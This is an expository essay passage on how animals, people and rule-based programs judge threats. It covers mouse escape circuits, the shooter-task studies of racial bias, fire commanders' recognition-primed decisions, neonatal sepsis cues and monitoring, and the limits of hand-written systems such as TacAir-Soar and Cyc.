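Mice respond more flexibly to approaching shapes. A laboratory mouse tends to freeze when a dark disc glides overhead like a passing hawk, and often runs for shelter when the disc expands like an attacking one. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* warns against equating detecting a predator with deciding to flee, as many earlier studies had done, because animals often notice a predator and stay where they are for a while.

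Two regions of the midbrain largely control the response to threat. The superior colliculus receives signals directly from the eye, and its activity increases with the strength of the threat. The colliculus excites cells in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, which start the escape. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* describes the colliculus as driving these cells "to threshold".

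To study the threshold, researchers put mice in an arena with a shelter and showed them expanding spots of varying contrast overhead. The mice fled more often and more vigorously from high-contrast spots, and a model that compared the level of threat with an escape threshold described both effects well. The connection between the two regions is weak and unreliable, which seems to create the threshold, because activity in the colliculus usually has to be strong and sustained to get through.

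When the researchers silenced the dorsal periaqueductal gray with a drug, the mice froze instead of running. Silencing the colliculus stopped them from escaping. Silencing the amygdala, which popular accounts often call the brain's fear centre, made the mice run less vigorously but did not clearly make them less likely to run.

Some of the same researchers then looked for what sets the threshold. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, studied inhibitory cells that sit among the escape cells and fire steadily even without input. They altered the cells genetically so that light could switch them on or off. Mice normally fled from a strong threat 88 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent of the time when the researchers activated the inhibitory cells as the threat appeared. Silencing the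 cells during a weak threat raised the rate from 28 to 78 per cent. The cells also help to end an escape. Activating them during the run often made mice stop short of the shelter, while silencing them tended to make mice overshoot it.

Inhibition from other brain regions also affects defensive behaviour. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, suppressing inhibitory cells in the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, a visual region, raised mice's escape rate in response to faint spots from 37 to 82 per cent. The mice also spent more time in the shelter and sometimes bolted for no apparent reason.

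Mice also learn from experience not to flee a threat they have met repeatedly without harm. *Threat history* considers several brain regions where this learning might take place but does not settle on one. Evolution also seems to adjust the threshold for escape. Running for cover works well in woodland, but keeping still works better on open ground. *How the Brain Decides to Flee or Freeze*, from Neuroscience News, reports that chemically dampening the dorsal periaqueductal gray in one species of mouse raised its escape threshold and made it behave more like a related species.

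A programmer could easily write "flee if the threat level exceeds the threshold" as a production rule, an if-then rule in a program. The program would also need numbers for the threshold, which changes with the animal's history, and for the threat level. In the experiments, the researchers set the threat level by choosing the contrast of a spot, but a programmer would have to work it out from whatever was in view.

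### Freezing and fear in people

Researchers can't silence parts of a healthy person's midbrain, so the evidence about people is less direct. It includes heart rate, body sway and brain scans.

Psychologists usually divide defence into stages according to how close the danger is. *The ecology of human fear* cites research on rodents that distinguished potential, distant and close threats. Recent studies of people use similar stages. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* (2026) describes the first, "pre-encounter", as entering a place where threats have appeared before, with no immediate danger. In the second, "post-encounter", the animal or person detects a threat, freezes and attends closely to it. In the last, "circa-strike", the attack is imminent or under way, and freezing gives way to fleeing or fighting.

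*Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* (2026) points out that which of these stages someone is in depends on how close the danger seems, which is not just a matter of distance, time or probability. This makes the stages harder to program as rules than they look, because a programmer could measure how far away a man is more easily than how threatening he seems.

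*Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, a 2026 review of how the brain suppresses pain, reports that coordinated fight-or-flight behaviour can occur without input from above the brainstem. The cortex still seems to register how close a danger is. In *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, activity patterns in the insula and part of the prefrontal cortex distinguished distant threats from imminent ones. Other patterns, in the amygdala and several other regions, tracked whether people faced zero, one or two electric shocks. Here too, the experimenters had set the level of threat.

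*Freeze for action* reports that unpleasant pictures are enough to produce two signs of freezing, a slower heart and less body sway, in people standing on a platform that registers small movements. *Defensive freezing and its relation to approach–avoidance decision-making under threat* found that the two changes went together from trial to trial while people waited to make a choice that could bring them money or shocks. The number of shocks at stake made no clear difference to how much the heart slowed.

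Freezing may help people to gather information before they act. In studies reviewed in *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat*, people with a larger drop in heart rate processed coarse visual features in preference to fine detail and looked less at things unrelated to the threat. This could help someone to notice a figure in a doorway, but might make it harder to see what he is holding. Animals that keep freezing at a warning signal may also never learn the action that would prevent the harm.

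In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, people's hearts slowed when they froze and sped up when they acted, and brain scans suggested that the periaqueductal gray was involved in the switch from freezing to action. The main results were the same in two independent groups of volunteers, but the link between heart rate and activity in that region differed between them. The outline of the human response is therefore fairly secure, but the details of the circuit remain uncertain.

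The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that much of the confusion about these circuits comes from calling them "fear circuits". In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he holds that people inherited from their animal ancestors a defensive survival circuit that detects threats and starts the bodily response. In his view, conscious fear comes from circuits in the cortex that deal with thinking. He suggests that the ability to detect and respond to danger may be older than nervous systems, and perhaps as old as life.

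Jaak Panksepp, another neuroscientist, took the opposite view. According to *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, he used studies of the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray in rats to argue that one inherited system produces both defensive behaviour and the feeling of fear in rats and people.

If LeDoux is right, the claim that nobody understands fear may be true of the feeling but much less true of the reaction. Even if Panksepp is right, a collision alarm does not need to feel fear to work.

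### Deciding whether to shoot

Fleeing from a dark spot requires no judgement about what the spot is, but a police officer may have to decide in under a second whether a man is holding a gun or a telephone. Psychologists study a simplified version of this decision in the "first-person shooter task". Participants see a series of pictures of streets and parks on a computer screen until a man appears with an object in his hand. They press one button to shoot if the object is a gun, and another if it is something harmless such as a wallet or camera.

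Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, analysed four sets of results with a model of evidence accumulation. In this model, a running total of evidence moves between two thresholds. If it reaches the upper one the person shoots, and if it reaches the lower one the person does not. Three quantities largely determine the outcome:

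- The drift is the average strength and direction of the evidence at each moment. A clearly visible gun pushes the total steadily upwards, but noise makes it wobble and sometimes carries it to the wrong threshold.
- The separation between the thresholds is the amount of evidence that the person requires. A wide separation makes decisions slower and more accurate.
- The starting point shows whether the person is already leaning towards one answer. Somebody who is "trigger-happy" starts close to the upper threshold.

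A fourth quantity covers the time spent on other things, such as taking in the picture and moving a finger.

If the total starts halfway between the thresholds, the chance of an error has a simple formula:

chance of error = 1 / (1 + e^(d × a))

Here d is the size of the drift and a is the separation, in units that set the noise to one. Suppose a is 1 and an unarmed man produces a drift of 0.94 towards not shooting. The person will shoot him 28 per cent of the time. If the drift weakens to 0.80, the error rate rises to 31 per cent. If the person then takes more care and widens the separation to 1.36, the error rate falls to 25 per cent. These separations are close to the averages that Pleskac and colleagues estimated for deadlines of 630 and 850 milliseconds. The drifts are illustrative, because the real participants did not start halfway.

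Participants leaned towards shooting from the start, and the scoring encouraged this. They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. With those scores, shooting earns more points on average than not shooting whenever the chance of a gun is above one in three. So part of what looks like instinct in this task was a response to point values the experimenters chose.

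### What race changes

Half the men in the pictures were Black and half were white. All the participants were white students. The largest data set came from the fourth study, in which 108 people each made 320 decisions with a deadline of 630 milliseconds. They shot 31 per cent of the unarmed Black men and 28 per cent of the unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 22 per cent of the armed Black men and 24 per cent of the armed white men.

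In the first study, which had a deadline of 850 milliseconds, the bias appeared in reaction times instead. The 56 participants were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men. They were slower to decide not to shoot when an unarmed man was Black than when he was white, although they shot fewer of the unarmed Black men.

Pleskac and colleagues found that race affected the drift. The same gun produced stronger evidence for shooting when a Black man held it, or the same harmless object produced weaker evidence against shooting, or both. If people were already inclined to shoot when they saw a Black man, before they had looked at the object, the model would show a starting point closer to "shoot". Pleskac and colleagues did not find this in any of the four studies, and in the first the difference went slightly the other way. The participants also tended to require slightly more evidence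 before deciding about Black men, perhaps because they were trying to control their prejudice.

The effect on the drift varied between studies. It appeared for guns in the first two, for harmless objects in the third and for both in the fourth. When Pleskac and colleagues combined the data, only the effect for guns was clearly different from zero, though not by much. *Pulling away from the trigger*, another study, found that participants shot armed Black men more often than armed white men but, unlike earlier research, no racial difference for unarmed men. The model also cannot show whether people treat race itself as evidence of danger or need less sign of a gun before they count it as evidence.

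It is unclear how far these results apply to trained police. Pleskac and colleagues note that in earlier studies officers tended to show the bias in their reaction times, not in whom they shot. This could mean that training removes the most important part of the bias, since a difference in reaction time may be tiny. In the third of the four studies, for example, participants took 627 milliseconds to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man and 616 for an unarmed white man.

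But the students with the longer deadline also avoided the usual errors, and the model still estimated stronger evidence for shooting when a Black man held the gun. Officers might have the same bias but avoid errors by requiring more evidence before they decide. If so, the bias could cause errors again when they have less time. The four studies cannot test this because no police officers took part in them.

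The task is also much simpler than police work. *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* calls it probably the closest experimental counterpart to a police officer's decision, but participants look at a still picture and nobody can shoot back. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review of 15 eye-tracking studies, includes more realistic experiments with video, virtual reality and live fire. It reports that officers who direct their gaze efficiently make more accurate decisions. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18 to 71 per cent. Where officers look may therefore matter as much as how much evidence they require, but the review's finding is about accuracy and doesn't settle the question about race.

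A program that matched these participants exactly would also reproduce their racial bias in how they treated Black men, which is a reason to question whether programmers should aim for an exact match. The participants may all have been unaware of the bias, and few would have included it in a list of their own rules.

### From a scene to a level of threat

The locust formula uses the width of an image and how fast it grows, both of which a camera can measure. The shooting model has no such input. Pleskac and colleagues worked out the drift from choices that people had already made. With their figures, a programmer could predict roughly how often similar students would shoot in similar conditions, but could not feed in a new photograph and get a decision, because the model doesn't include a way to turn a picture into evidence.

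Sullivan's judgement was most impressive in recognising the push-ups as evidence that the men might not be Taliban. Evidence accumulation models do not explain that step. He then had the fairly simple task of weighing the push-ups against what he already believed and deciding whether he had enough doubt to stop the launch. The models might describe that part quite well, although researchers developed them mainly for decisions that take a second or so, not several minutes.

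A programmer may not have to wait for that explanation. Edwards did not need to understand how pilots judge an approach to set his minimum cloud ceiling. Similarly, an engineer building a collision alarm mainly needs to know that the locust formula works for the sizes and speeds of the objects the machine will meet.

An older model of the shooting task, based on signal detection theory, assumes that a person looks at the scene once and shoots if the object seems sufficiently like a gun. This model can describe how often people shoot but not how long they take, so it missed the racial bias in the first study.

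The older model also led to the wrong explanation of an experiment in which Pleskac and colleagues blurred the objects. Participants missed more of the guns, as one would expect, but they also shot fewer of the unarmed men. Under the older model, this meant that they had become more cautious. According to Pleskac and colleagues, the harmless objects had looked slightly like guns, and blurring them weakened the resemblance. Someone who relied on the older model might try to prevent mistaken shootings by urging people to be careful, even though the mistakes came partly from what people saw.

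A programmer therefore needs some reason to expect a formula to hold in untested cases. For the locust, the reason is that experimenters could test a range of sizes, speeds and lighting conditions, varying one at a time. Nobody could do the same for everything that might happen on a hilltop.

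## Can experienced people say what they respond to?

Neuroscientists can't yet explain how the brain turns a scene into a level of threat, but a programmer could also ask the people who judge such scenes for a living. How much this helps depends on how much of their judgement they can state, and on how much of the rest a good interviewer can recover.

### Intuition as recognition

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), imagines an expert cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. Simon thinks she has summed up what psychologists know about expertise. He writes that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, the situation provides a cue, which gives her access to a memory that contains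 the answer.

Simon agrees with Polanyi that people cannot say which features they recognise a friend by, but he thinks recognition is easy to program as a set of production rules. When a doctor notices certain symptoms, one rule retrieves a diagnosis, and the diagnosis triggers another that retrieves a treatment. A rule's conditions can include the person's current goal, so the same cue can lead to different actions at different times. This partly answers the Dreyfuses' point about the pilot, for whom the terrain beyond the runway matters only if the landing goes wrong.

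Simon compares an expert's memory to an indexed encyclopedia. Experts can also reason, but he thinks much of their skill comes from recognition. Chess masters who play many weaker opponents at once have hardly any time to look ahead, yet they play only a little worse than in tournaments.

Simon describes the form that the knowledge would take in a program, but not how a programmer would find the cues to put in it. A production rule for recognising a friend needs cues as its conditions, and if the person who recognises the friend cannot supply them, someone else must.

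### How fire commanders decide

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed fire commanders for the US Army, which wanted to know how skilled people make decisions under extreme time pressure. Their paper, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), covers 32 incidents described by 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The interviewers asked for incidents that had been challenging or out of the ordinary, and most of those described were fires.

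Klein and colleagues identified 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have acted differently. Commanders usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing just two. In 127 cases, or 81 per cent, the commander recognised the kind of situation and knew what to do. Only three of these involved remembering a particular earlier incident. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back.

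The commanders compared options in 18 of the remaining cases and had to invent an option in 11. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local chiefs had seen. They argued over what to do, much as the standard theories of decision-making would suggest, and made almost no progress until they called in consultants with experience of such fires.

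Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first matches the situation to a familiar type, using cues at the scene, current goals and an understanding of what is causing what. Recognising the type gives the commander expectations about what will happen next and a list of usual actions, starting with the most typical. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action. If it seems to work, the commander gives the order. If it doesn't, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next, never comparing two actions side by side.

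One commander arrived at a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign, with two of his crew holding her arms and legs. The standard equipment was a harness that fastens at the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and the crew. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback. In less than a minute, he had ruled out both, remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind, and sent for one.

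The belt was designed to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists. Through recognition, he had quickly found an action that looked as if it would work, but it was not the best one available.

The figure of 81 per cent depends on how Klein and colleagues chose and classified the decisions. The commanders rarely felt that they were making a decision, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives. The interviewers also did not formally check whether different people would classify the answers the same way. However, they first asked about rules and comparisons between options, and turned to other explanations only when those questions led nowhere. This makes it less likely that they talked the commanders into agreeing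 with the model. Klein and colleagues present the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence.

Klein and colleagues also looked for rules that would apply in any context and that a complete novice could follow safely, and found none. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice, but a novice can't follow it safely because recognising when a roof is about to collapse takes skill. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy. The commander went up to feel it, because any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, and then ordered everyone off. Klein and colleagues think that nobody can describe the feeling, and that firefighters learn it only by walking on roofs that are spongy and roofs that aren't.

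The same commander used another cue that anyone could write down. If water is reaching the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It had not, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. An engineer might also replace the spongy feeling with a rule based on how far a roof bends under a given weight, without anyone having to describe what the commander felt.

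Klein and colleagues concede that if a rule can take account of context, it is hard to distinguish following the rule from recognising a type of situation. Simon's production rules can take account of context. The fire study is therefore good evidence against short, general rules for novices, but it does little to show that Simon is wrong.

### The floor that collapsed

One of the 32 incidents has become a popular story about intuition. In Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, a lieutenant's crew sprays water on flames in the corner of a living room, but the water has no effect. He notices that the room has become much hotter and quieter. "Without knowing why", he orders his crew out, and the floor collapses a minute after they regroup outside.

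This version closely follows a summary in Klein and colleagues' report, where the officer says he had no idea what was going on and credits a "sixth sense". An appendix to the report contains a longer account that the officer, a captain, gave ten years after the fire. In it, he could say what had bothered him. The water should have cooled the room but had not, and "the quietness got me". He had noticed the heat partly because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. The main fire was in the basement, so the water had little effect and the room could be both hot and quiet.

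The escape was also less orderly than in the popular version. The captain stayed behind to look for a man he believed was missing, though he had sent the man outside for a break. The captain jumped out of a window as the floor of the next room gave way.

The captain did not know what was causing the heat and the quiet, but by the time of the interview he knew that they had alarmed him. He'd had ten years to think about it and had since learned about the basement fire, so he might not have named the same cues on the night. Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of water, which had gone together in the fires he knew. Sullivan's push-ups were a similar mismatch.

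A programmer could write a rule for this fire, such as "if the room is quiet and still hot after a minute of water, leave". But someone would have to decide how quiet and how hot, and those thresholds would have to come from many ordinary fires. The captain had attended such fires, but an interviewer can't get the thresholds by asking him.

### An interview for finding cues

Klein's group developed its questions into a technique called the critical decision method. The interviewer asks about a real and preferably unusual incident, because people usually remember these better than routine ones, and lets the person tell the whole story first. They then put the events on a timeline and go through the story again. At each turning point, the interviewer asks what the person could see and hear, what they were trying to do, what else they might have done, and where someone with less experience would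 have gone wrong. In the fire study, the interviewers avoided simply asking "why", which encourages people to speculate about their own motives. Researchers still use the method. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes interviews about how people recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers used the interviews to design training for nursing students.

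Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter had earlier used the method to study the same illness in newborn babies, interviewing expert neonatal intensive care nurses about how they detected sepsis early. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), 36 per cent of the cues behind the nurses' correct diagnoses did not appear in the medical literature or in training materials. These cues included poor muscle tone, swelling and "sick eyes", and are now in textbooks and training materials for nurses. The danger was to the babies, so the study concerns the nurses' expert intuition, not their own defensive reactions.

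Over a third of the cues had never been written down, but nurses could name them when asked in the right way. A name is not always enough for a programmer. "Sick eyes" is a label for an impression, and a student who has seen a few such babies may learn to apply it, but a machine could not check for it until someone worked out what the eyes look like. Poor muscle tone is easier because a doctor can test for it.

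The cues also came from diagnoses that turned out to be right. A list of what nurses noticed in infected babies cannot show how often the same signs appear in babies who stay well, and a rule that ignored this might raise false alarms constantly. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, partly dealt with this problem by also asking 19 nurses about mistakes. The study looked at necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel dies and which kills between 20 and 40 per cent of the babies who get it. Militello asked the nurses for a case in which they had rightly suspected the disease, then one in which they had wrongly suspected it, and then one they had missed.

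The nurses' answers came surprisingly close to a set of production rules:

- If one or two early signs of bowel trouble appear, such as an increase in the baby's girth, suspect the disease and watch for more signs.
- If two or more of these appear together with signs of infection, tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that staff can stop feeding the baby and examine it further.
- If any late sign appears, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, call the doctor immediately.

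This was a real gain, because textbooks of the time often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. But one of Militello's signs of infection is the "look of the baby", which is no easier to program than "sick eyes". Nearly every early sign can have an innocent explanation when it occurs alone, and the experienced nurses searched the baby's chart for one before they worried. Militello intended the framework for new nurses, who could fill in such details with experience.

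Five of the 19 nurses had spent only one to three years in neonatal intensive care, and to Militello's surprise they described much the same strategies as the experts. Perhaps two years of nursing is enough to learn them. But *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* describes another study, of how experts and novices recognised sepsis in children, in which the experts' accounts contained more cases where something violated their expectations, as the heat and quiet had violated the captain's.

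### What experts leave out and what they get wrong

Experts who explain a task without such prompting leave out a great deal. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching how to open an emergency airway through the front of the neck. They compared what the experts said with a master list of 46 steps drawn up after interviews with three more surgeons. On average, the experts left out 71 per cent of the medical knowledge on the list, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time.

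The figure for decisions is the least reliable, because the list included only five. When the researchers later interviewed the same three experts about the procedure, the experts described an average of 20 steps unaided and 31 once the interviewer began to prompt them.

The experts could therefore describe much of what they had omitted, but hadn't thought to mention it. Since 15 steps were still missing after prompting, it makes sense to interview more than one expert. But the study can't measure how much knowledge no surgeon could put into words, because the master list included only steps that at least one surgeon had described.

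Experts may also give the wrong reasons, which is worse for a programmer than giving none. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. In one of their own experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice.

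Klein and colleagues knew of this work but thought it did not undermine their interviews. They cited several replies disputing the strongest version of Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion, including one by Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson. They also argued that an officer reconstructing what he saw and heard at a fire is in a different position from someone speculating about a choice in an unfamiliar experiment. That seems right, but the captain may well have noticed the heat and the quiet and still have left because of something else, perhaps a faint sound he never consciously registered.

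Whether experts correctly identify what they respond to matters more to a psychologist than to a programmer. Suppose a nurse says that a baby's colour alarmed her, when she was actually reacting to the way the baby lay. Colour can still be a useful cue for a machine, but only if babies of that colour are infected more often than others. Checking this requires medical records, not more interviews with the nurse. Interviews also don't show whether an expert's hunches deserve trust in the first place, a question that Klein later took up with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

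### A monitor for the same illness

Other researchers looked for signs of sepsis in premature babies' heartbeats. A healthy baby's heart rate varies slightly from beat to beat. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, sepsis reduces this variation and causes brief dips in heart rate. The researchers developed a score, HeRO, by fitting a statistical formula that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours from the lack of variation, the dips and the irregularity of the rhythm. A score of two means twice the usual risk.

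They then tested the score in a randomised trial of 3,003 babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, in nine intensive care units. All the babies had standard monitoring, but staff could see the score for only some of them. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* gives the results:

| | Score hidden | Score displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 10.2% | 8.1% |
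| Deaths after infection | 19.6% | 11.8% |

The first row is equivalent to about one fewer death for every 48 babies. The second row shows a larger drop but is less reliable, because it covers only babies in whom doctors found an infection. Staff who saw a high score may have ordered more tests and found milder infections, which alone would lower the death rate among infected babies. The first row counts every baby, so extra testing cannot distort it in this way.

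The score used little of what the nurses knew. It does not depend on the eyes, muscle tone or swelling, but on patterns in the heart rate that a nurse could hardly see. In the hours before a diagnosis, the babies' average heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute, while the average score rose clearly. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*, a 2025 review, notes that heart rate variation can fall before a baby shows any outward sign of illness. There is some overlap, since Militello's nurses counted more frequent episodes of slow heart rate among their signs of infection. But the pattern as a whole was more familiar to obstetricians, who see something similar when a baby is in distress before birth.

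Like Edwards with his minimum cloud ceiling, the monitor's designers did not need to know how the experts judged the danger. But according to *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis*, a 2024 review, how well the score predicts sepsis depends strongly on how premature the baby is. Staff therefore still have to interpret the score in the context of the particular baby, as the nurses did with their own cues.

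The monitor also relied on staff to go to the cot when its score rose and decide whether the baby looked ill. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, an account by the team behind the trial, stresses that the team added only the score, with no alarms, thresholds or required actions. The formula was therefore not a complete explicit rule. The trial compared staff who could see the score with staff who could not, and did not test the score without staff.

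## Can enough hand-written rules reproduce the judgement?

The heart-rate score gave staff a number and left the decision to them. Many AI researchers thought a program could make the whole judgement if people wrote enough rules for it, and governments and companies paid for serious attempts from the 1970s to the 1990s.

### The case for enough rules

A fire commander with 23 years' experience may have attended a few thousand fires, yet can deal sensibly with one that differs from all of them. The commander cannot have stored a separate answer for every possible fire, so whatever they learned must be more compact than that, and perhaps compact enough for someone to write down.

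People who write the judgement down as rules also have some advantages over any single expert. They can question several experts and combine the answers, as researchers did when they drew up a list of 46 surgical steps. They can add a rule whenever the program makes a mistake, and the program will keep it. A program can also hold thousands of rules, each with as many conditions about context as its author likes. Klein and colleagues found no rules that a novice firefighter could safely follow in any context, but they were looking for rules short enough to teach.

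Nor does the program have to be perfect, since the people it would replace are not. Sullivan, after all, began by ordering the launch.

### How a rule-based program runs

A production-rule program has a list of current facts and a list of rules. It finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, chooses one, carries out its action and starts again with the changed facts. Suppose a program controls a kitchen hob and an extractor fan, has detectors for smoke and flames, and uses these rules:

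1. If there is smoke, record that something is burning.
2. If something is burning, switch on the fan.
3. If something is burning and there are flames, cut the power to the hob and sound the alarm.

A pan of oil catches fire, and the detectors report smoke and flames. At first only rule 1 matches, because the program has not yet recorded that anything is burning. Once it has, rules 2 and 3 both match, and the program must choose between them. Many programs choose the rule with more conditions because it is more specific, so here the program applies rule 3 and turns off the hob.

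On the next cycle, the program skips the rules that have already fired on the same facts. That leaves rule 2, so the fan comes on and draws the flames up into the duct. Each rule looked sensible when its author wrote it, but the author now has to add "and there are no flames" to rule 2.

### A million rows

For any finite list of yes-or-no cues, a complete set of explicit rules can in principle be written as a table that lists every combination of cues with the right action beside it. Twenty cues would need 2^20, or 1,048,576, rows. At ten seconds a row, one person could finish the table in about a year of eight-hour days without a day off.

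Every extra cue doubles the table, however, and with 40 cues the same person would need about a million years. With that many cues, writing rules by hand is practical only if a far shorter list gives the same answers. A rule that mentions only three of the 20 cues covers every row that agrees on those three, which is 131,072 rows, or an eighth of the table. If most cues rarely matter, a few dozen rules might be enough. But if changing any single cue always reverses the answer, no rule can leave out a cue, and the person would need to write 524,288 rules, one for every row that calls for action.

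Real judgements are presumably nowhere near that extreme, because nobody could learn such a judgement from a few thousand cases. But the rule for a judgement can be short when written in terms of some cues and far too long to write out in terms of others. An experienced nurse can treat "sick eyes" as one cue, while a programmer who has only the pixels of a photograph may have to describe it as an enormous number of pixel combinations.

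The table also depends on someone having chosen the right cues. "Is anyone exercising?" would probably not have been among the 20 cues for Sullivan's hilltop, because of the problem of relevance. Four American soldiers doing push-ups would then be in the same row as four insurgents sitting still, and no entry in that row could be right for both.

### Simulated pilots

TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft, was one of the largest attempts to write down combat judgement. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing it in 1992, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The armed forces wanted simulated pilots that trainees could not tell from real ones.

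The researchers drew on military experts and documents, which describe a mission as a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. They kept that structure and added rules that could interrupt it when the situation changed. They also linked the rules to their source documents and interviews, so that others could check where a behaviour came from. Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, counted more than 4,500 production rules, which carried out over 400 "operators", or units of action and reasoning.

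In a 1997 exercise called Synthetic Theater of War, TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours. By then it could carry out most of the missions the US military flew in such aircraft, according to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999).

The RoadRunner training exercise in July 1998 was a closer test because the program flew alongside people. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that its aircraft made more than 200 flights in five days. Their main jobs were to attack air defences and enemy airfields while other aircraft escorted them. For the first two days, the program's aircraft shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainee pilots did, but neglected their own missions while chasing them. This was partly the escorts' fault, since an unprotected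 bomber has to fight its way through. By the end of the week, the trainees had improved, and the simulated bombers almost always reached their targets.

During the same exercise, a human pilot who had lost his flight leader mistakenly joined up with one of TacAir-Soar's aircraft and followed it until a controller corrected him. Nielsen and colleagues offer this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a person. The evidence is rather weak, because it comes from one confused pilot looking at the outside of a simulated aircraft, and flying plausibly in a straight line for a while is not difficult.

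The usual test was also lenient. Experts watched the aircraft and accepted any behaviour that fitted a plan a human expert might follow. Jones and Laird acknowledge that behaviour can look right to an observer without coming from anything like a pilot's reasoning. They argue that TacAir-Soar's reasoning was nevertheless realistic, because the program worked with much the same information, controls and deadlines as a pilot.

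TacAir-Soar received the kind of information a pilot has only after interpreting what he sees. When another aircraft came into view, the simulator supplied a symbol for it, labelled with its height, heading, distance and type. Jones and Laird defend this on the grounds that expert pilots are thoroughly practised at reading their displays and the view outside. That is reasonable for a model of tactics, but it leaves out the interpretation, which is the part of the judgement that is hardest to write down. The equivalent on the hilltop would have been a simulator that gave Sullivan four symbols labelled "American".

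### Writing down common sense

TacAir-Soar's rules covered one profession. A program that judged what people were doing on a hilltop would also need everyday facts, such as that most people sleep at night and that goatherds stay near goats. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write down this sort of common sense. His staff entered facts and rules in a logical language, and the program could derive others from them.

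Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a "person-century" of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. That is roughly 40 axioms per person per working day. By 2016, Cyc contained facts such as that an apple falls if you let go of it and that an apple is not bigger than a person (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*).

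In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times his minimum, and estimates of the work ran as high as 2,000 person-years. Lenat also predicted that, with enough knowledge, Cyc would learn for itself by reading, but reading never replaced the work of its staff. Businesses found some uses for Cyc, but it did not acquire anything like a person's general common sense.

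Cyc's staff wrote down millions of common-sense facts over more than 30 years but never finished. That may have been inevitable, or the project may have needed more staff. Either way, Cyc is good evidence that writing rules by hand is an impractical way to acquire common sense, even if a complete set of rules exists.

### The knowledge bottleneck

Researchers who built expert systems, programs meant to give advice as a specialist would, came to call this problem the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". People could supply rules only slowly, while computers could apply them very quickly. Each rule usually took the time of an expert, who might forget to mention much of what mattered, and of an engineer, who had to learn enough of the subject to notice what was missing.

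One solution was to have experts write the rules themselves, without an engineer. *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, by Pool, Murray and colleagues, describes a large experiment in which military experts with no background in logic used special software to write rules for criticising battle plans. The results showed weaknesses as well as strengths in the software, and Pool and colleagues still find it challenging to get complex logical rules from such experts.

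More rules also mean more ways for them to interfere with each other. The hob went wrong with only three. With 4,500 rules there are about ten million pairs. Most pairs will never match at the same moment, but somebody has to find the ones that do.

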